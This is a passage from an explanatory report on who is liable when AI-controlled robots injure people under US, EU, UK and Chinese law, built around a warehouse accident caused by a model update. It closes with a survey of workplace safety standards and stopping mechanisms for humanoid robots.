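The injured person usually holds none of the necessary data. Some of it may be in the robot, which the leasing company could collect and repair. The maker may have the rest on its servers, and if a planner ran in the cloud, the model developer may hold both the record of its instructions and the only copy of the old version. The warehouse has the security video. A case about a conventional robot arm shows how this can go. Manufacturing Dive reports that a worker named Hinterdobler sued over an injury at Tesla's Fremont factory from an arm made by Fanuc. He believes that Tesla has video of the incident, but says the company has not let him see it despite several requests. He also alleges that Tesla changed its safety procedures for the robot afterwards. (Federal evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove a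 defect, though they may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.)

Chambers explains that a company must preserve relevant evidence, including the product itself, once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. A robot maker will probably anticipate one as soon as it hears about a serious injury. The model developer may not have heard about the injury and could routinely delete the old version of its model, so the injured person's lawyer needs to write to every company involved within days. Once the suit begins, each side can demand relevant documents in proportion to what is at stake, and can subpoena outsiders such as the employer.

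Expert evidence may be a bigger obstacle than access. Under the federal rules, the party calling an expert must show that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable, and judges consider whether others can test it and whether it has a known error rate. Replays should do well on both criteria. But Ramakrishnan points out that people who understand frontier models often have friends, shares or research access at the companies that build them, and may not want to testify against those companies. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and get no fee if they lose, so months of work on a model can be worthwhile for a $3 million injury but probably not for a broken finger.

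The malfunction doctrine gives plaintiffs a cheaper way to show a defect. In many states, jurors may infer a defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident normally results from a defect and the evidence doesn't show that something else was the sole cause. A loaded crate hitting somebody on a routine job seems to qualify. But the inference only gets the case to the jury, and the maker can still argue that the supervisor phrased the instruction oddly, that the integrator put the shelves too close to the walkway, or that the driver stepped into a marked lane. If the jury found the driver 20% at fault, a $3 million award would fall to $2.4 million in most states, and in a few the driver would get nothing.

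Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces, includes systems whose outputs influence physical surroundings, so it covers robots. A maker may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

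### When the robot changes after the sale

Courts traditionally judge a product as it was when it left the seller. The robot in the warehouse example was fine then, and the dangerous software arrived later. Ramos writes that courts have no clear framework yet for products like this.

The claim against the maker still looks reasonably strong. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that somebody else altered the product after the sale, but here the maker made the alteration. The sensible approach would be for a court to treat the update as a new product and judge the robot as it was after installation. Even if the court refused, the maker would have to defend the update in a negligence claim.

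The defence is stronger when the customer made the change, such as by training the robot further on the customer's own site or refusing an update that fixed a known fault. Cases involving robots that keep learning from each customer are harder still, because two units that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a year later. The injured person would need evidence of that robot's state on the day of the injury.

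A maker can also have duties long after the sale. Sharkey cites a section of the third Restatement that requires sellers, in some circumstances, to warn about substantial dangers they discover later. She also cites Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries, in which the US Supreme Court held that turbine makers could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added. That decision applied maritime law to equipment that needed the added parts, so it is a less general precedent than her account suggests. A duty to warn could matter in practice for robots because a maker whose machines are connected may learn of a near miss the same day, and jurors will want to know why it had not warned its other customers by the next morning.

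### Do the existing rules cope?

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that courts can handle most of these questions with conventional rules or small changes to them. Defective design and unreasonable conduct are objective standards, so a court can apply them without knowing how the AI reached its decision. Ramakrishnan similarly points out that judges decide whether a driver was careless without relying on neuroscience. In March 2026, a California jury found two social media companies liable for designing addictive platforms, so jurors can evidently treat software as a badly designed product.

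*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and design-defect rules are harder to apply when an opaque algorithm is part of the cause of an injury and nobody can identify a human error. It calls liability without proof of fault a viable option. Tschider (2024), in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, writes that contracts between the companies involved can obscure where a problem began and make the victim less likely to recover any compensation.

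The dispute is partly about how specifically to describe an accident. Anyone could have predicted that a robot carrying heavy loads near people would sometimes make a wrong movement, even if nobody could have predicted the particular swing it made in response to a particular instruction. Courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, and *Operational Agency* cites Restatement commentary that treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Unpredictability therefore seems a poor defence, especially when developers' own published success rates are well below 100%, which makes it hard for a maker to claim that an error was a surprise.

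The sceptics have a better argument, that errors can be foreseeable without it being clear what the maker should have done about them. If the maker capped the speed, fitted the stop and tested the update properly, and the robot still hurt somebody in a way that no known design would have prevented, the maker wins under risk-utility and the injured person bears the loss. Courts can decide such a case under the existing rules, but with a robot that improvises, these accidents could make up a large share of the total. Strict liability would put their cost on the maker.

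*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability a "siren song", but there are two compromises. Geistfeld would return to consumer expectations, which adequate warnings would help set, so that not every accident counts as a malfunction. But makers could lower expectations by warning about everything, and the delivery driver never saw the warnings. Ramakrishnan would let jurors infer negligence when a model clearly malfunctions, which spares the victim an expensive investigation but still lets a careful maker defend itself. This second approach seems more workable for robots.

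Both of them are working on the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which could influence judges who have never seen such a case. The ALI approved the project in October 2024 and was still discussing a draft with its members in June 2026. The existing rules are probably good enough for accidents like the one in the warehouse, where a cap or a stop was available. The sceptics' case is stronger when a robot does the wrong thing gently and skilfully.

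### Robots at home

Home robots are used by customers who aren't experts, and children may be nearby. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer also writing for CLM, describes NEO, a humanoid that the company 1X sells for $20,000 or rents out for $499 a month. He estimates that it is roughly 60–70% autonomous, with a remote human operator in a headset doing the rest. If NEO hurts a guest, the parties first have to establish from the logs whether the model or the operator was moving the arm. If the operator was careless, it would be a fairly ordinary negligence case against 1X.

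Makers will often argue that the owner misused the robot. That defence works only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a company that advertises a robot you can simply talk to will struggle to argue that a vague request was unforeseeable. If somebody says "put that away" when a kettle and a toy are on the table, the robot could ask which one they mean. The injured person can argue that a robot designed to ask would have been a safer alternative design, although current models often fail to notice when they need to ask.

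Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the most immediately usable claim. Buyers need to know, for example, whether the robot can reliably tell a child from an adult, and when it might topple or grip too hard. But a warning is a weak substitute for a safeguard in a house with a toddler.

The terms of sale give the maker only limited protection. A disclaimer generally does not defeat a strict liability claim for physical injury, and Ulmer and colleagues observe that disclaimers have little influence on jurors. An arbitration clause helps the maker more because it can keep the buyer's claim out of court, but it usually doesn't bind a guest who never agreed to it. Stewart expects the first serious home-robot lawsuit to resemble the early cases over Tesla's Autopilot, with the maker blaming the user and both sides fighting over the data.

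## How do the EU, the UK and China assign liability?

In the US, a person hurt by a robot's bad judgement may lose because nobody can point to a safer design, but EU law does not require the person to identify one. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation even if it was careful. The directive replaces one from 1985, and no court has applied it yet, because it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

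Which rules apply depends on when somebody first supplied the product in the EU, by sale or lease, not on when the accident happened. Robots already at work in Europe therefore stay under the 1985 rules unless an update substantially modifies them, in which case the directive treats them as newly supplied on the day of the update. Product safety law, such as the EU Machinery Regulation, may define what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must go beyond what the maker foresaw in its first risk assessment and must also add a hazard or increase the risk. A maker that sold a robot in November 2026 and replaces the robot's foundation model in 2027 could therefore fall under the new rules. This gives the maker a reason to include "future model updates" in the original risk assessment, though a court might doubt that such a general phrase covers any particular update.

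(The old and new rules don't quite meet. The new articles cover products supplied after 9 December and the old ones cover products supplied before that date, so a robot first supplied on the day itself fits neither. An introductory paragraph suggests that the new rules should apply.)

### When is a robot defective under the directive?

The directive treats software as a product in its own right, whether it sits in the robot or runs in the cloud. That question is still open in US courts. The directive does not treat information or bare source code as a product. A model's file of learned numbers seems to be more than information, since the numbers determine how the robot's arm moves once a computer runs them, though a developer might argue otherwise. A model inside a robot should be covered even if it is not an AI system itself, because the directive also covers components, which include any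 intangible item built into a product or connected to it. This matters because the directive names providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and the EU's AI Act treats a foundation model as only one part of such a system.

The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the buyer expected. This helps the delivery driver in the warehouse example, who neither chose the robot nor read its manual. The maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker must also allow for some misuse, such as an operator's lapse in concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children.

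Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. The European Parliament and Council go further in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret the articles. They write that a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Read literally, this would cover almost every accident with a general-purpose robot. But recitals do not bind courts as articles do, and judges will more likely use this one to reject a manufacturer's excuse that the robot taught itself the dangerous movement. They would still have to decide whether the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

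Comparing the model with its earlier version is very useful to an American plaintiff but carries slightly less weight here. A product is not defective solely because a better one exists, including a better version of the same software. The driver can still use the earlier version as evidence, along with the fact that a robot hit somebody during a routine job.

The EU test also suits the case of the robot arm that carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The victim would not need to propose a better model and could argue that people are entitled to expect a household or warehouse robot to keep liquids away from live sockets. But nobody knows yet how safe the public is entitled to expect such robots to be. A court could compare the robot with a careful human worker, other robots, or no robot at all, and the directive does not specify which comparison to use.

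### Proving the defect

The driver must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. National law sets the standard of proof, which can be high. A German judge, for example, normally has to be fully convinced, so a bare probability is not enough. The directive therefore helps the driver get evidence and eases the burden of proof.

To get access to evidence, the driver must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The warehouse's security video and a statement from the supervisor might be enough. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. Defendants may have to compile documents that do not yet exist. The court can also require them to present technical evidence in an understandable form, so a maker might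 have to produce a readable timeline of the instruction, the model version and the robot's movements instead of a raw log of joint positions.

Only the parties to the case have this duty to disclose evidence. The directive leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law, and the model developer may hold some of the most important records. The driver therefore has a good reason to sue the developer as well as the maker, if only to get that evidence.

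The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The driver shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A robot that lacks a legally required log of its own operation also falls under this heading.
- The driver shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.
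- Despite disclosure, proving the defect would be excessively difficult, particularly for technical reasons, and the driver shows that a defect is likely.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot swinging a loaded crate into a bystander looks similar, but the maker would probably blame the instruction or the driver. A judge who sees a real dispute over whether anything malfunctioned could refuse the presumption.

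The last route fits a foundation model better. The recitals name machine learning as a complex technology, and they give as an example of excessive difficulty a claim that would require someone to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The driver need not explain why this particular system is hard to understand. Judges do not measure likelihood in percentages, but suppose for illustration that the evidence makes a defect 65% likely and that a national court would normally require 90%. The driver would lose under the ordinary standard and win under this one, unless the maker rebutted the presumption with evidence.

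Once the driver has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury. For example, a blow from a crate is a typical injury if the defect is a tendency to swing loads without checking for people. If causation is excessively hard to prove, the driver again only needs to show that the defect likely caused the injury.

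### Whom can the injured person sue?

The robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component that it built in or agreed to. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the robot defective. In the warehouse example, the driver can therefore sue the frontier developer directly, even without a contract with it. If both companies are liable, the driver can collect the full sum from either one. If a national court divided liability for a $3 million injury 70:30 between maker and developer, the developer would normally end up paying $900,000. If the maker had gone bankrupt, the developer could have to pay the full $3 million.

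The developer faces this exposure only if the model caused the defect. If the model made an understandable error and the robot was defective only because it lacked a separate stop, the developer has a defence. A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's maker. Google DeepMind's model cards, which rule out safety-critical use, would help prove this. The driver could reply that the model and the robot were both defective, because a model can be less safe than people may expect even if a better robot would have contained its mistakes.

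When the maker is based outside the EU, the driver can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the robot may be liable. These rules matter more for humanoids than for most products because most humanoids come from Chinese makers. A small importer may be the easiest company to sue but the least able to pay. If the leasing company is only a distributor, it becomes liable when it fails to name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of the driver's request.

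An integrator can unintentionally become liable as though it had built the robot. This happens if it replaces the robot's model with another one without the maker's agreement and the change counts as a substantial modification. The integrator can then avoid liability only by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected, which would be hard because the model decides every movement.

Open models are partly exempt because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A maker that builds such a model into its robot is liable for the model's defects, and the original developer is not. But supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. Nvidia gives away the weights of GR00T and sells the chips that robots use to run models like it, so an injured person could argue that the free model is part of the chip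 business, though no court has decided the point. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications consultant about to release his own app, suggests that free tools on a company's website could also count as commercial, but he says he isn't certain.

The warehouse only used the robot, so it is not on the directive's list. A claim against it has to be brought under national law.

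### What can the companies argue in defence?

The maker would probably first argue that the robot was safe on delivery and that the fault arose later. This was a standard defence under the 1985 directive. The new directive removes it for defects in software, updates and connected services within the maker's control, and for missing updates that the robot needed to stay safe. The maker has control if it can send updates itself or agrees to another company sending them. In the warehouse example, the maker installed the developer's update itself, so it cannot use this defence.

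When developers retire models quickly, a robot's maker may have no replacement to offer if someone later discovers a dangerous fault in one. The directive does not require the maker to supply updates, but the maker may still have to compensate people injured because a necessary update never came. The maker is in a better position if it offered the fix and the warehouse failed to install it.

Blaming others helps the maker or the developer less than it would in most US states. If a supervisor or an integrator also made a mistake, the driver's compensation does not fall, although the maker may be able to recover money from them afterwards. Compensation can fall if the injured person was also at fault. The maker and the developer cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the driver.

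The most interesting defence for AI is the development-risk defence, under which a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under the manufacturer's control, did not allow anybody to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company itself knew. Robot makers may argue that nobody could find a rare failure among millions of possible scenes, but that argument would probably fail in the warehouse example, because running the new model on the familiar instruction often enough would have revealed the failure. The cost of that testing is irrelevant, because the defence concerns only whether the defect was discoverable. The defence is more likely to succeed if a model fails in a way that no known test could have exposed. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude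 this defence, and they can introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work.

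If the crate lands on the driver's foot and smashes the driver's own phone, the directive covers both losses, even if the driver also uses the phone for work. It does not cover the stock in the crate, a damaged conveyor or the day's lost business. It also excludes damage to the robot itself, because the robot is the defective product. The warehouse would have to recover these losses through its lease, its insurance or national law. In factories and warehouses, a robot will probably damage goods far more often than it injures people, so most accidents there may never lead to a claim under the directive.

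National law cannot cap total liability for injuries, as Germany's old statute did at €85 million. An insurer or other body that has compensated the injured person can take over the claim where national law allows it, so it can still recover the cost from the maker and developer. The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product's release. A substantial modification restarts the ten years.

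### Which member states are ready?

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament scheduled the vote on its act for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the act had passed. The federal law gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

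Austria will be late. Januschewsky checked the Austrian parliament's website on 4 December and found that the justice ministry's draft had finished its public consultation on 12 November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill. A full count of the other 25 states will be possible only once they have notified the Commission of their laws.

When a member state misses a deadline, the European Commission usually sends a letter of formal notice, which gives the state two months to reply and complete the overdue work. The Commission can then issue a reasoned opinion and eventually take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. The court can impose fines, but this process does not compensate injured people.

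In the meantime, a person injured in a member state that has missed the transposition deadline cannot rely directly on the directive against a robot maker, because an untransposed directive does not create obligations for private companies. The national court has to interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. That might be enough to treat software as a product, but a court would struggle to read a new presumption of defect into a statute that contains nothing like it. The injured person may also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay in a second lawsuit.

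### Does the reform go far enough?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have helped people obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The driver can therefore use the first law's presumptions against the maker and the developer, but has to rely on ordinary national rules against the warehouse.

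Andrea Bertolini, a law professor in Pisa who wrote a study on AI liability for the European Parliament in 2025, argues that the reformed product liability rules keep the main weaknesses of the old ones. Injured people still have to prove a defect and a causal link, which requires experts and money, and the development-risk defence remains. He would prefer to hold a single operator, one that victims can easily identify, strictly liable for high-risk AI. That operator would pay first and then recover the money from other companies.

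Defenders of the directive can reply that it changes the most important part of the old rules. Under those rules, a claimant without access to the model could do little, but a company that withholds evidence now faces a presumption against it. German business evidently expects this to have an effect. The German chambers of industry and commerce responded to the government's bill in DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), which calls for procedural fairness and singles out the disclosure rules.

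The reply is convincing for a severe injury like the one in the warehouse, where the sum at stake can pay for lawyers and the presumptions should relieve the driver of most of the burden of proof. For a broken finger, Bertolini's argument is stronger. Defendants can rebut every presumption, and terms such as "likely" and "excessive difficulties" will need years of litigation before anyone can predict the outcome cheaply. His criticism also applies when a robot causes an accident through a mistake that a court considers acceptable, because strict liability for defects gives the victim nothing if there was no defect. A new campaign for an EU liability law is trying to reopen the question.

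### The United Kingdom

Since leaving the EU, the UK has continued to use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, its version of the 1985 directive. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 changed product safety law but did not reform strict liability (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

The 1987 Act defines a product as goods or electricity. A robot counts as goods, and a component inside it can be a product too. It is much less certain that software supplied without a physical medium is a product, because English courts have traditionally treated a disk as goods but not the program on it. The law firm Pinsent Masons therefore describes the regime as one for physical products. An injured person can still argue that bad software made the whole robot defective, but may have to prove negligence to claim against a frontier developer that supplied its model over the internet.

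The Act also deals poorly with updates. A maker has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and in the warehouse example the robot worked properly for weeks. The driver could argue that the relevant product is the updated robot, or that the robot was already defective when supplied because it depended dangerously on untested updates. Either argument might succeed, but the driver would need neither under the EU directive. The British development-risk defence is also more generous to producers than the EU version. It depends on whether a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered the defect, which brings back some of the questions about reasonable conduct that strict liability was meant to avoid.

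The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, regards the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", according to Wiggin's *Product Liability*. Its consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems in the definition of a product, count downloads as supply, and update the defences for digital products. In cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence, the proposals would add a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing risk. "Exceptional" sounds narrower than the EU's "excessive", though much will depend on the drafting.

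The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. For at least the next year, and probably longer, a British driver hit by the crate would have a weaker claim than a German driver, particularly against the model developer.

### China

China has no special liability statute for robots, so a court would start with the Civil Code. Its product liability rules make the producer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of fault. The injured person can claim against either the producer or the seller, and whichever pays can recover from the other if the other was responsible for the defect. A producer that discovers a defect after the sale must warn customers or recall the product, and is liable for additional harm if it fails to do so properly. Courts can add punitive damages when a company knowingly sells a defective product or fails to take those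 steps, and someone dies or is seriously injured.

A separate statute, the Product Quality Law, defines a defect as an unreasonable danger or a failure to meet a national or industry safety standard. It also exempts the producer from liability if the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or if science at that time could not have revealed it. As in the UK, the overnight update makes it unclear which date counts as entry into circulation. The duty to act on defects discovered later helps the injured person if the producer already knew that the update was causing trouble, but not if this was the first accident.

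People other than the producer are usually liable only if they were at fault. The warehouse could owe compensation if its supervisor used the robot carelessly, and so could somebody who tampered with the software.

*Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee at Hangzhou's intermediate court, set out a "layered liability" approach to harm from AI-powered robots. The name suggests that courts would examine each party's role separately instead of holding one company liable for everything, and the Civil Code's mix of strict and fault-based rules would support that. In the warehouse example, the maker could be strictly liable while the court examines the warehouse's conduct separately. A local judge's explanation does not bind other courts, and only the Supreme People's Court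 can issue judicial interpretations that apply nationwide. Still, Hangzhou's judges may see such cases early because Unitree is based there.

The model developer's liability is the least certain part. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had invented a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the court classified the AI-generated content as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused actual harm. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes this as part of a fault-based framework that Chinese courts now apply to generative AI.

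A developer whose planner sends instructions to a robot from the cloud could cite that ruling and argue that it provides only a service. The comparison is imperfect because a false address does no harm until somebody relies on it, while a motor command moves a crate directly. A model that comes installed in a robot is also hard to separate from the machine. But if courts accepted the argument, the robot maker would face strict liability and the outside developer would be liable only for proven fault. The distinction matters less in China than elsewhere, because makers such as AGIBOT and Galbot train their own models and would be liable as producers anyway.

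Hangzhou also has China's first local regulation specifically for embodied AI, the Chinese authorities' usual term for AI that acts through a physical body. It took effect on 1 May 2026, according to *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026). China Daily's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* lists the regulation's main provisions as a legal definition of these robots and support for research, pilot testing, real-world use and access to data. The regulation is meant to promote the industry, and those provisions do not change who pays when a robot hurts somebody.

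## What safety rules apply at work?

The outcome of a lawsuit over a robot can depend on whether the robot met the safety rules of its time. A breach can trigger the EU directive's presumption of defect, and an American plaintiff can use a published standard as evidence that a safer design was feasible. But engineers wrote most of these rules for machines that repeat a program behind a fence, so they are poorly suited to a humanoid that shares an aisle with workers.

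### How engineers make a conventional robot safe

Workplace safety rules for robots start with a risk assessment. The US regulator OSHA describes the usual method in its manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*. A team lists every task that people will do in or near the robot's space, including changing a light bulb above the robot or walking past it. The team then identifies the hazards of each task and picks a protective measure for each hazard. Two identical robots in the same plant need separate assessments, because one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

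A general-purpose robot already complicates this step because nobody can list all its jobs in advance. The warehouse could restrict the robot to a list of assessed jobs, but would then give up much of the versatility it is paying for. Otherwise, the assessor has to assume the robot will do the most harm that its reach, top speed and strength allow.

The main protective measure for most industrial robots is a fence with an interlocked gate or a light curtain that stops the robot when somebody walks through it. When people and robots share a space, engineers mostly rely on two other methods.

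One is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows down, then stops before anyone can touch it. Suppose somebody walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed safety engineers commonly assume. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and an arm moving at one metre per second takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.96 metres in that time and the arm about 0.35, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is at least 1.3 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. If the robot couldn't begin stopping until a VLA finished a 1.6-second chunk of movement, as in *CLIFT*, the distance would grow to about 5.5 metres.

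The other is power and force limiting, which permits only gentle contact. OSHA refers to a table of force and pressure limits for each part of the body, which are intended to avoid pain. The robot must not touch the face, temples or throat. The safe speed depends on the moving mass, so a robot holding a heavy crate has to move more slowly than one with empty hands.

Both methods depend on the stop working when somebody needs it. Functional safety is the engineering used to show that the chance of it failing is below a stated limit. Safety engineers grade protective functions from performance level a to e, and industrial robots commonly need level d. The heise article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives the range for level d as a 0.00001% to 0.0001% chance of a dangerous failure per hour, which is at worst one failure per million hours. For 500 robots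 that each work 2,000 hours a year, that is at most one dangerous failure a year on average across the fleet, and it hurts somebody only if they need the stop before anyone notices the fault. Engineers reach such figures by using parts with known failure rates and duplicating them, so that the robot can still stop if one part breaks.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power usually makes a stationary arm safe, but a humanoid without power falls over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever triggered the stop. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. By a rough calculation, a humanoid that size releases about 500 joules when it topples, compared with 30 joules for a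 15 kg crate swinging at two metres per second.

Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop, according to its *Built for the Real World*. It then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with the controller failed. The safety computer is now inside Digit and can perform a "category 1" stop. In this kind of stop, the motors lose power only after the robot has come to a smooth halt, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

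A controlled stop requires working legs and a suitable floor. If a knee motor fails, the robot may fall whatever the safety computer commands. To keep people clear of a fall as well, roughly the robot's height must be added to the 1.3 metres in the example above. The total is nearly three metres, which is at least as wide as many warehouse aisles.

### Why the model cannot be the safety device

Nobody can currently show that the model that moves the arms is reliable enough to also keep them from hitting people, although in principle it could do both. By the statistical rule used earlier for injury rates, demonstrating even the weakest version of level d by testing alone takes three million hours without a dangerous failure. If a new model arrives every three months and each robot works 520 hours in that time, finishing the test before the model is out of date would take about 5,800 robots,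 which is more humanoids than all the world's factories and warehouses received in the first half of 2026.

Running two copies of a model doesn't solve this either, because copies that receive the same images will tend to make the same mistake, whereas two relays rarely fail at the same time. Two different models would help somewhat, though they may have learned from similar data and make some of the same mistakes.

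Current models are also nowhere near the target. If a robot met one person an hour and made the wrong decision 7% of the time, as the ER 2 planner did in Google DeepMind's human-proximity test, it would fail 70,000 times as often as level d allows. (A test score does not translate directly into a failure rate per hour, but no plausible conversion closes a gap that large.)

### A certified layer around the model

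Robot makers usually leave the model uncertified and put a much simpler safety system around it. This system has its own sensors and computer, checks a few quantities such as speed and distance, and overrides the model when one of them goes outside its limit. Agility Robotics describes Digit's safety computer this way, saying it intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. In the warehouse example, such a system could have slowed the arm as soon as a person came within range.

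However, it can only enforce limits on what it measures, so it would not detect mistakes like the robot carrying milk over a power strip or leaving a crate half off a shelf, where the crate could fall on somebody an hour later.

The safety layer also has to detect people, which is harder for a robot that handles objects. A conventional laser scanner stops a machine when anything enters its zone. A humanoid has to walk up to crates, so it needs a detector that can tell a person from a stack of boxes, which in practice means a trained model. That model also has to be certified, but this is more manageable because detecting people is one narrow task that engineers can test heavily, and the maker can leave the detector unchanged when it updates the VLA. Agility Robotics is contributing to a specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and wants makers to measure how often the AI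 fails and to keep monitoring it after the sale.

### What the standards cover

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. The American version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of the ISO standard, for robot makers and integrators, and adds a third for businesses that use robots (The Robot Report, *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots*, 2026). ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard now refers to a "collaborative application" instead of a "collaborative robot". This change is useful because the same arm may be safe near people when it holds a sponge and dangerous when it holds a knife. Certifying the arm therefore cannot establish that it will be safe in every future job.

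No published standard properly covers a humanoid robot in a factory, as BSI, the British standards body, explained when it made the case for a new one.

| Standard | Main subject | Status | Gap for a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised in 2025 | Does not address the risks of moving around |
| R15.06-2025 | The US version, plus rules for users | Released in October 2025 | Same gap in the parts taken from ISO |
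| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Excludes robots that must balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Published | Does not address industrial sites |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Leaves installation to a later part |

The most important standard for humanoids is the draft ISO 25785-1. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose travel is entirely remote-controlled. National standards bodies still have to vote on the text. DIN, the German body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to make it a European standard too.

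These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. But without them, a maker of walking robots has no agreed safety benchmark to show a customer, an insurer or a jury.

### Agility's Digit 5

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot for work near people without barriers. Earlier Digits had to stay behind physical barriers, which limited sales. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a customer cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting reduces the risk from a loss of balance, since the robot has a much shorter distance to fall. Agility calls its aim "cooperative safety", which means that the robot shares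 a space with people at a safe distance, without touching them.

Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites by then. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the statistical rule would only show that serious injuries happen less than about once in 22,000 hours. The robots also worked behind barriers during those hours, so the record is weak evidence about a new model that works without barriers. Agility seems to accept this. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reports that the first units were due to reach customers in December 2026, and that wider deployment would follow once the company had gathered safety data.

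Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs remain a bigger risk near people than similar machines on wheels. Most warehouses have flat floors, so a person hurt by a falling robot could argue in court that a wheeled base was a safer alternative design, and the maker would have to explain why the robot needed legs.

### The rules in the United States

The US has no federal workplace safety rule specifically for robots, according to OSHA's *Robotics*. General rules apply instead, mainly those on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance. States that run their own safety programmes may have stricter rules.

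Where no specific rule fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible measure would have reduced it. An employer can hardly claim that nobody had recognised the danger of a robot hitting people, and a model card that prohibits safety-critical use, like DeepMind's, would make that even harder. The better defence is that no accepted standard yet sets out what a careful user of a walking robot should do.

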